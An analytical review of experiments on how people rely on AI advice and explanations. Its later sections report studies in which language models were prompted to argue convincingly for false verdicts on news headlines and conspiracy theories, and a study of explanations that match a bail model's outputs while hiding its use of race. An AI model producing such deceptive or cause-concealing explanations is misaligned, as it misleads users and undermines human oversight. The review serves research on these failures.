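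The mazes support the argument but also show that it needs the cost-benefit account, because verifiability may be necessary for an explanation to help but isn't enough. Written directions let a person verify the exit as conclusively as the coloured line does, yet they didn't help. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree that depends partly on effort. On an easy maze, the line was conclusive and quick to check, but it made no difference because people could find the exit themselves.

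A line that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, but a line that crosses a wall doesn't prove that it is wrong, because another path might reach it. In the experiment, a crossed wall always meant a wrong exit, so the check was more informative than it would be with an AI that sometimes finds the right exit by a bad route.

Fok and Weld also describe a maze in which they expect a coloured line not to be enough to check the AI's answer. The maze has three reachable exits, and the person must say which is closest. A valid path to the AI's choice doesn't show that the other two exits are further away, so the person still has to find the paths to those. If the AI drew the shortest path to each exit, the person could compare them. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the same problem applies to any advice that one option is the best, since evidence about that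 option alone can't show that it's better than the others. A passage from a trusted source can settle a simple factual question, though, which is why sources may help people check a chatbot's answer.

### When people are unsure of the answer themselves

Solving a large maze takes effort, but everyone knows what a valid path looks like. Many real decisions are hard because several answers seem plausible. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of difficulty in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, with 200 participants who read short biographies and decided whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All of them saw a real model's prediction, and 97 also saw feature-based explanations that marked the words for and against that prediction.

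The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI to help them. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular of the five professions, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. The researchers called a biography easy if it scored below 0.25 (more than 80% of people agreed) and hard if it scored above 0.5 (fewer than 60% agreed). They analysed 14 biographies that the model got wrong. They had chosen ones where most people in a small pre-study disagreed with the model, so participants who agreed with it were probably influenced by it.

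On easy biographies, people followed the wrong prediction less often when they saw the highlighted words, although the researchers had expected the highlights to make no difference there. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies the highlights may have increased overreliance.

This looks like the opposite of the maze result, where explanations helped on the hard items. The results probably differ because people could check the maze explanations for themselves. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, however large the maze. But if someone can't tell whether a biography describes a physician or a surgeon, knowing which words led the model to predict "surgeon" doesn't help them judge whether it was right. The result also fits the book reviews, where highlights raised accuracy on AI errors that most people could spot unaided.

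The evidence is modest. The interaction between difficulty and explanations was only just significant (*p* = 0.039), and the corresponding interaction for accuracy was not (*p* = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues also analysed only the model's errors, so we can't tell whether the highlights improved discernment on easy biographies or made people reject correct predictions more often as well.

### Making people stop and think

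People may not bother to check an explanation even when they could. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing functions. These are measures, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, that interrupt a doctor's first impression.

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, estimating how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. A careful person could catch this by comparing the list with the photograph.

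In the ordinary versions, the suggestion and explanation appeared at once, in one case with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The forcing versions worked in three ways:

- People had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- People waited 30 seconds for it while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- People worked in the answer-first design, which researchers have also tested on doctors.

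The analysis covered 199 people. When the AI was wrong, the forcing versions reduced the share who chose its wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%, and raised the share who found the right one from 8% to 27%. People without the AI found the right one 49% of the time on the same meals. So even with the forcing versions, many people made mistakes they would probably have avoided on their own. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another.

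Over all the meals, however, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that people followed its right advice about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. Discernment therefore rose from roughly 8 points to 19. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making it take more effort to copy the AI, which would discourage people from copying right and wrong suggestions alike.

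Buçinca and colleagues also report that people disliked the versions that protected them best, though the evidence for this is mixed. People rated the forcing versions as significantly more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these versions slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them, but neither difference was significant. The clearer evidence is that people who trusted and liked a version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

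The benefit may also depend on who is using the system. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly raised the share of fully correct choices among people who enjoy effortful thinking, from 2% to 11%. Among others, the share rose only from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance. But both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient to remove, so it is less clear that forcing helps one group more than the other.

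### Matching the explanation to the person's trust

Forcing everyone to slow down also burdens people who are already too sceptical. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to intervene only when someone trusted the AI too much or too little. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. Each person worked through 30 cases, answering before and after seeing the AI's advice, then learning the right answer and rating their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

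When doctors had first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. In these cases, they also rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The figures come from a group of 20 doctors, and the researchers didn't assign trust at random, so doctors who trusted the AI more may also have differed in other ways, such as how sure they were of their own diagnosis.

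The researchers then used a language model to write two kinds of narrative explanation. People whose trust was 4 or lower saw a supporting explanation, which argued for the advice. People whose trust was above 8 saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the advice might be wrong. Used this way, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% across the tasks, and counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23%. Final accuracy rose in both cases. Explanations were less useful when they appeared every time, and doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations.

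Both kinds of explanation improved decisions, even though neither depended on whether the advice was right. Srinivasan and Thomason add overreliance and underreliance to get a total, which in the earlier notation is *w* + (1 − *r*), or 1 minus discernment. Supporting explanations reduced this total by 9–38% and counter-explanations by 19–36%, so discernment rose. But people may not have become better at judging the advice. In signal detection theory, someone with a fixed sensitivity *d′* has the largest gap between *r* and *w* when their threshold is neutral. A very trusting or very suspicious person can therefore gain discernment just by moving their threshold towards neutral.

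A delay alone had some of the same effect. On the science questions, making highly trusting people wait 10 seconds after they saw the advice reduced overreliance and improved their final answers. When trust was low, showing a message that the AI was thinking for 10 seconds before the advice did not help. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait before people could answer, so some of their benefit may have come from the wait.

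The comparisons are also weakened because an explanation can change how much someone trusts the AI later, so the people who reach a low-trust moment in one group may differ from those who reach one in another. The method relies on asking people about their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways to infer trust from behaviour alone, but none identified moments of high or low trust accurately enough to replace the question.

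## Right advice with wrong reasons

In the maze experiments, a line that crossed a wall always meant that the advice was wrong. With most AI systems, an error in the explanation doesn't guarantee that the advice is wrong. A language model can justify a right answer with a false claim or support a wrong answer with accurate facts.

Suppose someone asks an AI whether a dolphin is a fish or a mammal.

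| Advice | Explanation | What a discerning person does |
|---|---|---|
| Right: mammal | Right: "It breathes air and suckles its young." | Accepts both |
| Right: mammal | Wrong: "It has a coat of fur." | Rejects the reason, but accepts the advice if there are other grounds for it |
| Wrong: fish | Right: "It has fins and lives in the sea." | Accepts the facts, but rejects the advice |
| Wrong: fish | Wrong: "It breathes through gills." | Rejects both |

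The last row includes systems that argue for a false verdict on purpose, as in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024).

These choices are easy for anyone who already knows what a dolphin is. Someone who knows only that dolphins have no fur can tell that the second explanation is false, but a false explanation doesn't show that dolphins are fish. How much they should doubt the advice depends on how often the AI gives wrong reasons for right answers, compared with how often it does so for wrong ones.

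In an invented example, an AI gives the right answer in 800 of 1,000 cases. It gives wrong reasons for 10% of its right answers (80 cases) and 60% of its wrong ones (120 cases). If a person spots a wrong reason, the chance that the answer is right falls from 80% to 40% (80 of 200 cases). But if the AI gives wrong reasons equally often for right and wrong answers, the chance stays at 80%, and a person who rejects an answer because of a wrong reason will usually be rejecting a right answer.

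### Art Deco, Art Nouveau and Georgian buildings

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when right advice comes with a wrong explanation. They asked 160 people in the United States to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles that most people can't easily tell apart. Participants read a description of each style and sorted six photographs alone. They then sorted twelve more, with or without an AI's help, and a final six alone. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

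The researchers assigned 40 people to each of four groups. One group had no help, another saw the AI's advice, a third saw the advice with a right explanation, and the fourth saw it with a wrong one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote the explanations, and the researchers checked them. The wrong ones mentioned things visible in the photograph but gave the features of a different style. Participants couldn't catch the error just by looking at the building, but they could reopen the style descriptions and compare.

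| Group | Accuracy on the twelve | Accuracy alone afterwards | Change from first test | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Advice, right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Advice, wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

The advice was always right, so the accuracy of each group that received it, on the twelve photographs, equals the share of advice the group followed. People followed the advice less often with wrong explanations than with right ones (*p* = 0.021), but the difference was less than one photograph in twelve. They did not do measurably worse with wrong explanations than with none. The experiment can't measure discernment because nobody received wrong advice, so a person who copied the AI every time would have scored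 100%.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations also damaged people's ability to do the task alone afterwards, but their tests give this little support. In the final test, the group that had seen wrong explanations scored nine points below the group that had seen right ones, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.085). The group that saw right explanations was also about seven points ahead before anyone saw the AI, judging by each group's final score minus its improvement.

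The researchers put more weight on how far accuracy fell once the AI's help ended. It fell by 22.7 points in the group with wrong explanations, but it also fell by 22.5 points in the group with advice alone. A large fall is unsurprising in both groups, since they had just lost advice that was always right.

There is better evidence that the wrong explanations affected what people believed about the styles. At the end, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. People who had seen wrong explanations scored lower than people who had seen only the advice (*p* = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests). They also scored lower than the other two groups, but not significantly.

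Wrong explanations may therefore have left people able to recognise the buildings but with false ideas about what defines each style. This is plausible because the AI still labelled all twelve photographs correctly, and people can learn from correctly labelled photographs without any explanation. The group with right explanations didn't describe the styles any better than the group that saw only the labels.

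Wrong reasons seem to have done more harm in a small experiment by Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, reported in *Explanations considered harmful*. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles, with answers and explanations from a simulated ChatGPT. In one puzzle, the AI rightly advised discarding the word "flowers" from a list, but explained that the other words were colours when they were all names of flowers. Students answered less accurately when right advice came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one (*p* < 0.001), and the effect was largest among the weakest students.

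The students were not significantly less confident in their answers when the explanation was misleading. Cabitza and colleagues infer that the students noticed nothing wrong with it, but also propose that bad explanations made students distrust good advice. These two accounts are hard to reconcile, since someone who sees nothing wrong with an explanation has no reason to reject the advice because of it. Perhaps some students applied the false rule themselves and arrived at a different answer. The misleading explanations also seem to have come with different puzzles from the sound ones, so accuracy may have dropped partly because those puzzles were harder.

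### Birds and expertise

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested all four combinations of right or wrong advice with a right or wrong explanation. The 136 participants, recruited mainly among birdwatchers and people who work with nature, saw twelve photographs of birds, three for each combination. For each photograph, they named the species, saw the AI's advice and explanation, and answered again. A short test beforehand divided them into 83 experts (average score 84%) and 53 non-experts (39%).

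Some participants saw a sentence describing the bird, mentioning features such as a yellow belly, a striped breast and a grey head. Others saw the three photographs that were most similar according to the AI's image features. The researchers counted an explanation as right if it fitted the species the AI had named, so when the AI named the wrong species, a right explanation fitted that species instead of the bird being identified.

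When people were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer more often if its explanation was also correct. This effect was stronger among non-experts, for both sentences (*p* = 0.05) and photographs (*p* = 0.03). Wrong explanations therefore led to underreliance mainly among non-experts, who most needed the advice.

When the AI was wrong, experts were better than non-experts at keeping their own right answers. Whether the explanation was right made no significant difference when it was written in sentences. When it consisted of photographs, people gave up right answers more often if the explanation was right, judging by the sign of the coefficient, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite. This makes sense, because three photographs of the same wrong species form a consistent case for it, while a mixture of species looks suspicious. Some of the "wrong"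 photographs even showed the correct species. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler but showed three photographs of Tennessee Warblers.

The study provides little evidence on whether wrong reasons can persuade non-experts to abandon right answers, because they started with so few. The improvements that Morrison and colleagues report imply that non-experts correctly named only 6% to 8% of the birds on their own. With the AI, they correctly named 43% to 46%. The AI was right on half of the photographs, so they seem to have followed its right advice most of the time.

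Experts improved from 48% to 57% with sentences and from 46% to 55% with photographs. This was complementary performance, but the researchers had deliberately chosen half of the photographs from the AI's errors. On the larger set they drew from, the AI was right 86% of the time, which would be much harder for an expert to improve on.

This balanced design also meant that a wrong explanation was equally likely to accompany right and wrong advice. Except with the photographs that gave the answer away, treating a wrong explanation as a sign of wrong advice would not have helped participants. Adding words such as "definitely" or "might be" to the explanations had no significant effect either.

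### Explanations that match the outputs but hide the causes

All these explanations were wrong about the case, but an explanation can also be wrong about the system. Many methods explain a complex model by building a simpler one that gives nearly the same outputs, then showing people the simple one. Researchers measure the match by counting how often the two agree:

fidelity = 1 − share of cases in which the explanation and the model give different outputs

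Some researchers use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, but in this formula it measures only agreement on outputs, which doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes how the model reached them. Suppose a lender's model rejects every applicant born abroad and approves everyone else. In the lender's records, everyone born abroad lives in the north of the city and everyone else lives in the south. The rule "reject applicants from the north" agrees with the model on every record, so its fidelity is 100%, but the model never used the address. The rule and the model would disagree about an applicant born abroad who lives in the south.

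*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves the general point with two features that always have the same value. If the model uses one and the explanation uses the other, their predictions match in every case. Features in real data rarely match so perfectly, but the feature missing from the explanation may still be easy to reconstruct from several others. Rules that never mention race can reproduce much of what a model does with race if they use facts that vary with race, such as where people live.

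They tested how this affects people's judgement using a model for bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The data covered about 32,000 US defendants. They first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted it to consider past jail terms and past failures to appear in court.

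Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. The model consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could show it to some students and test whether people who knew how it worked would trust it. Other students saw one of three explanations of it, also written as if-then rules. The researchers asked all the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

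| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only 41 students took part in this stage, about ten for each version, so the percentages are rough. But the gap between 10% and 70% is very large, and the students' written reasons confirm that race and gender mattered most to them.

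The students read carefully and applied a sensible standard, but they wrongly assumed that a model ignores race if its explanation doesn't mention it. The researchers' warning that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes, was evidently not enough. Being able to ask questions may help more. When six other students could explore different explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it. This is only a promising sign, because the group was so small.

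These explanations hid the important features entirely, but explanations can also be partly faithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how faithful an explanation must be for people to understand a system. They showed 200 people wavy curves, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map marked either exactly that stretch or a shifted one that only partly overlapped it. Participants practised with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions without feedback. Someone guessing would be right half the time.

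| Overlap between heat map and true stretch | Right predictions | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

A heat map that was 70% faithful was therefore almost useless. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some people predicted the AI's decisions well but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what it was using. Similarly, Spitzer and colleagues' participants could recognise a style but described it badly. People's ratings of the explanations, including how well they felt they understood the AI, were related to their accuracy only when the heat map was fully faithful.

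The task was deliberately abstract so that participants couldn't use common sense. People who know a subject may do better with an imperfect heat map because they can sometimes tell when it marks the wrong thing.

### Empty reasons

The law students responded to the content of the explanations. Some researchers suspect that people may also respond to the presence of a reason, even an empty one. The idea comes from an experiment that the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published in 1978. A stranger approached people at a university photocopier and asked to use it first.

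| Reason given | Agreed to a small request | Agreed to a large request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, so the second reason adds nothing. It still worked about as well as a real reason when the request was small, but made no difference when the request was large. The psychologists concluded that people often respond to the familiar form of a request followed by a reason, and think about the content only when more is at stake.

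Only about 15 people heard each version of the small request. Valerie Folkes partly replicated the study in 1985 and disputed its conclusion. She found that people agreed less often when the reason was something the stranger could have controlled, which implies they were paying attention to what the stranger said.

Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), using a prototype that recommended food. Some participants saw a real explanation, and others saw a sentence that looked like an explanation but gave no useful information. According to Cabitza and colleagues' summary, people trusted the system about as much with the empty explanation as with the real one.

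This evidence is suggestive but weak. The experiment had 30 participants in three groups, too few to rule out a sizeable difference between real and empty explanations. It also measured self-reported trust, and people may trust a system without following it when it is wrong. Baer and colleagues cite conflicting studies, some in which incorrect explanations raised trust and others in which nonsensical or inaccurate ones lowered it. In the maze experiments, written directions made no measurable difference to overreliance, which also counts against the idea that any explanation is enough to make people rely on a system.

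### Teachers, professors and gendered words

Explanations with real content can also lead people to judge advice by how the reasons look instead of whether the advice is right. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision Making* (2024). An AI system classified the subjects of 134,436 biographies as teachers or professors. Participants read biographies with the AI's advice and decided whether to override it. The explanations highlighted either words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "schools", or words that indicated gender, such as "he" and "she".

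In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary published by the University of Texas, Gallaga reports that people overrode the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlighted words were gendered. They suspected the AI of gender bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than when the highlighted words were relevant to the job.

The suspicion was reasonable, since "she" is poor evidence that someone is a schoolteacher. But an AI that relies on poor evidence can still be right about a particular person, and participants couldn't tell from the highlighted words when it was right.

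The effect of such overrides on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, and people reject an extra 4.5% of its right advice and an extra 4.5% of its wrong advice. They gain 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9 points of accuracy where the AI was wrong and lose 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6 points where it was right, so they end up 2.7 points less accurate. Some might accept that loss for fairer decisions, but Gallaga quotes De-Arteaga as saying that the explanations led to neither better nor fairer decisions.

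Morrison and colleagues summarise the study as showing that highlighting words relevant to the job led people to make more errors based on stereotypes. An AI can pick up gender bias from its training data and still highlight words that seem legitimate, and people who see only those words have little reason to suspect the advice.

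## News headlines: explanations that argue for a false verdict

An AI can mislead people with a wrong verdict alone. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how much an explanation adds. They asked 589 Americans to judge news headlines with help from an AI that was wrong about half the time. Some saw only the AI's verdict that a headline was true or false, and others also saw a narrative explanation. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw an explanation ended up further from the truth than those who saw only the verdict.

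The researchers had a language model argue for verdicts they knew to be wrong, so these explanations were deceptive in the strict sense, unlike the wrong reasons chatbots often give by accident.

### Twenty-eight headlines, each argued both ways

The explanations came from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model and the most advanced one available at the time. The researchers gave it 12 sample explanations based on reports by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. For each of 40 headlines, they then had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…" to produce five honest explanations, which argued for the right verdict, and five deceptive ones, which argued for the wrong verdict.

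A program ranked explanations higher if they were close in meaning to the headline and repeated few words. After instruction from a professional fact-checker, the researchers checked the facts and logic of the top-ranked explanations. They discarded unsuitable ones, then removed others at random until about half of each kind were logically valid. This left 28 headlines, 17 true and 11 false, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two kinds did not differ measurably in length, tone, reading level or subjectivity.

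One true headline reported that rats had overrun a Chipotle restaurant in New York, eating avocados and attacking staff. The honest explanation was that a customer had described the rats to a newspaper. The deceptive explanation was that the story came from a British tabloid quoting unnamed managers, and that no reliable outlet had reported it. Someone who had never heard the story could easily find the deceptive explanation more careful.

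"Honest" means only that an explanation argued for the correct verdict. The honest explanation for a 2022 headline about President Biden's falling approval ratings called him the vice president, so some people saw a correct verdict with partly wrong reasons.

Each participant judged 20 headlines in random order, rating each from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). They then saw the AI's feedback and could revise their rating. The slider started at their first rating, so participants who didn't move it kept that rating.

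*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, the 2024 preprint of the same research, reports that 300 of the 589 people saw an explanation with every verdict and 289 never saw one. Everyone saw both true and false headlines, and both right and wrong verdicts.

### What the verdict did and what the argument added

Danry and colleagues report that a deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. They report that adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered it in true ones by a further 0.72.

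The appendix shows that the figures for true headlines are interaction terms. They measure how far the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones, so we have to add the two together:

effect of a deceptive verdict on true headlines = 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01

effect of a deceptive verdict with an explanation = 0.71 + 0.32 − 1.72 − 0.72 = −1.41

The corresponding effects on false headlines are +0.71 and +1.03. All four figures compare deceptive feedback with honest feedback of the same kind, not with people's ratings before they saw it. Adding the terms of the statistical model gives the average final rating in each situation. Discernment here is belief in true headlines minus belief in false ones.

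| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Honest verdict and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive verdict and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

Most of the drop in discernment came from the false verdict, which lowered it by 1.72 points even without an explanation. Adding the deceptive explanation lowered it by another half point, enough that people believed false headlines slightly more than true ones.

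In the table, belief in false headlines rose by 0.25 points when a deceptive verdict came with an explanation. The published coefficient is 0.32 because it also includes the 0.07-point drop in belief that honest explanations produced.

The honest explanations raised discernment by 0.22 points. Under the break-even rule, with a gain of 0.22 and a loss of 0.50, explanations like these would improve discernment overall if the AI were right more than about 69% of the time and people still reacted the same way. In the experiment, the AI was right only about half the time, and average discernment was lower with explanations (0.94) than without them (1.08).

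The effect of explanations did not extend to trivia. Another 610 people went through the same procedure with statements such as "The black box in a plane is black", which is false. With a deceptive verdict alone, they rated false statements 3.48 on average and true ones 2.43. Adding a deceptive explanation did not significantly change either rating.

The preprint suggests that people are easier to convince about trivia because less is at stake, so a verdict alone is enough. Participants may also have known less that would lead them to doubt the verdict. Those who saw the false trivia rated their knowledge of it lower than other participants rated their knowledge of the false headlines, though there was no such difference for true statements. The 2025 paper includes the trivia results in its appendix tables but discusses only the headlines, so readers of the main text could easily overestimate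 how generally explanations add to the harm.

### Are deceptive explanations more convincing than honest ones?

The researchers' claims grew stronger over time. In 2022 they wrote that deceptive systems that give explanations were "just as convincing" as honest ones. By 2024 they were calling the deceptive systems "more convincing", and the title of the 2025 paper says that deceptive explanations change people's beliefs "more often".

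The 2022 claim came from a smaller experiment. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just As Convincing As Honest*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) had 128 people judge 14 headlines before and after seeing a GPT-3 explanation. The researchers scored each rating for accuracy, giving more credit for confident correct answers.

| | Before the explanation | After an honest one | After a deceptive one |
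|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |

Averaged over true and false headlines, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24, so "just as convincing" fairly describes the averages. However, the researchers inferred this from the drop in accuracy under deceptive explanations, which doesn't show that those explanations were as convincing as honest ones. They also told some participants that the explanations came from a human fact-checker and others that they came from an AI, but this made no significant difference to accuracy or trust.

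For the later claim, Danry and colleagues measured how far each rating moved after an explanation, regardless of direction. Honest explanations moved ratings of false headlines by 0.39 points on average and ratings of true ones by 0.54. Deceptive explanations moved them 0.29 and 0.40 points further than honest ones did. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, meaning they had not committed to it before collecting the data. It also measures the average size of the change, not how often people changed their minds.

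One explanation can change a person's estimate more than another without being more convincing. Suppose someone thinks a headline has a 25% chance of being true, which is odds of one to three, and treats an explained verdict as evidence strong enough to triple those odds or cut them to a third. If the AI argues that the headline is true, their estimate rises from 25% to 50%. If it argues that the headline is false, their estimate falls from 25% to 10%. When the headline is false, the deceptive explanation therefore moves them by 25 points and the honest one by 15, even though they found both equally strong.

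People in the experiment were in a similar position with the false headlines. If nearly everyone who changed a rating moved towards the AI's verdict, we can work back from the final ratings to the starting ones. False headlines started at about 2.0 and true ones at about 3.25. On a scale from 1 to 5, this gives the following estimates:

| Headline | Explanation | Room to move | Actual change | Share of the room |
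|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Honest | 1.0 | 0.39 | 39% |
| False | Deceptive | 3.0 | 0.68 | 23% |
| True | Honest | 1.75 | 0.54 | 31% |
| True | Deceptive | 2.25 | 0.94 | 42% |

By this measure, honest explanations were more persuasive about false headlines and deceptive ones were more persuasive about true headlines. The same calculation for the 2022 experiment gives the opposite pattern. On false headlines, deceptive explanations produced 59% of the possible shift and honest ones 45%. On true headlines, the figures were 21% and 66%. This measure is only one way to correct for people's starting points, but the reversal suggests that neither kind of explanation has a stable advantage, which is closer to what the researchers claimed in 2022.

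GPT-3 is several generations old, and a stronger model might argue better for either side. Each person took part in only one session, so the experiment can't show whether they would have learned to distrust an AI that kept misleading them. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the research, adds that participants came from one country and worked in a controlled online setting.

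In a more recent test with stronger models, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had several leading language models argue for or against conspiracy theories (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). The models kept their standard safeguards, but the researchers' instructions allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower people's average belief in the theories, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Compared with people whose AI had argued against a conspiracy theory, those whose AI had argued for one rated the AI as more informative and collaborative and reported more trust in AI.

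The results were not completely symmetrical. Arguing against conspiracy theories produced more large changes in belief than arguing for them. It also had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts people wrote, while arguing for the theories had little effect. Corrections afterwards reversed the increase in conspiracy belief.

Costello and colleagues tested arguments about conspiracy theories rather than explanations attached to a verdict on a headline, so they did not repeat the headline experiment. But their findings also fit "just as convincing" better than "more convincing", and show that the problem did not disappear as models improved.

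### Valid and invalid arguments

A deceptive explanation can give a reason that, even if true, does not support its verdict. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if the verdict would have to be true whenever the explanation was. One false headline was that Anthony Fauci, a senior American health official, had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The deceptive explanation was that he had been honoured for his research on H.I.V. and for encouraging international cooperation. This is invalid because someone can be honoured for such work without winning a Nobel Prize.

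The honest explanation for the same headline was that it was false because Barack Obama had won the prize in 2009. This reasoning was also invalid, since Obama's win doesn't rule out Fauci winning in another year.

The researchers report that invalid deceptive explanations lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points compared with valid ones (*p* = 0.02). This figure is another interaction term. Among honest explanations, invalid ones went with slightly higher belief in false headlines (0.12 points), so the net difference between invalid and valid deceptive explanations is 0.12 − 0.35 = −0.23. The model gives these average ratings:

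| Deceptive feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a valid explanation | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| Verdict with an invalid explanation | 2.35 | 2.46 |
| Verdict alone | 2.39 | 2.61 |

When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, adding an invalid explanation, one that didn't support the verdict, seems not to have made people believe the headline any more than the verdict alone did. This suggests that people aren't persuaded by just any explanation. But they still believed these headlines more than people who had received honest feedback, because the verdict itself had influenced them. For true headlines, whether the explanation was valid made almost no difference.

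The evidence on validity is weaker than the *p*-value makes it appear. Only four of the 11 deceptive explanations for false headlines in the preprint's list were valid, so a few memorable headlines could have produced the difference. One of the four is also only doubtfully valid, because the headline claimed that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it, but the explanation said only that he had offered to buy it.

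The researchers say they restricted this analysis to people who saw explanations, which would leave about 6,000 ratings, but their table lists 11,780, the total from everyone who judged headlines. The averages for valid and invalid explanations may therefore include people who saw no explanation.

In the preprint, researchers examined the same question differently, by having GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, estimate how strongly the public would think each claim supported the verdict and how likely people would be to believe the claim itself. Deceptive explanations with high support scores were associated with greater belief in false headlines. Their believability scores made no significant difference.

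For true headlines, the preprint reports that perceived support had a large effect towards disbelief (−1.36). Adding the coefficient for false headlines (1.26) gives a net effect of only −0.10. Both analyses therefore suggest that the quality of the reasoning mattered mainly when the AI was defending a false headline. However, the scores were a model's estimates about human readers, and the researchers ran this analysis after seeing their main results.

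Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could help protect them. It might help with the Fauci explanation, but half of the 28 deceptive explanations were logically valid. For example, the AI labelled a headline about President Biden's 2022 visit to American troops in Poland as false, on the grounds that he had never visited troops there. The verdict follows logically from that false claim, so a reader needs to know or look up the facts to spot the error.

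### Reflection, trust and self-rated knowledge

After the headlines, participants answered three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In earlier research, people who scored well on it were better at recognising false news. Danry and colleagues found no significant evidence that high scorers were misled less by deceptive verdicts, with or without explanations. Three questions measure reflection only crudely, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

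Trust in the AI was more clearly related to belief. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 0.32 points more belief in false headlines when people saw only a deceptive verdict, and about 0.35 points more when they also saw an explanation. These figures are similar, so there is no sign that trust made the explanations themselves more persuasive. However, people answered the trust questions at the end, so those who found the AI convincing may have trusted it more as a result.

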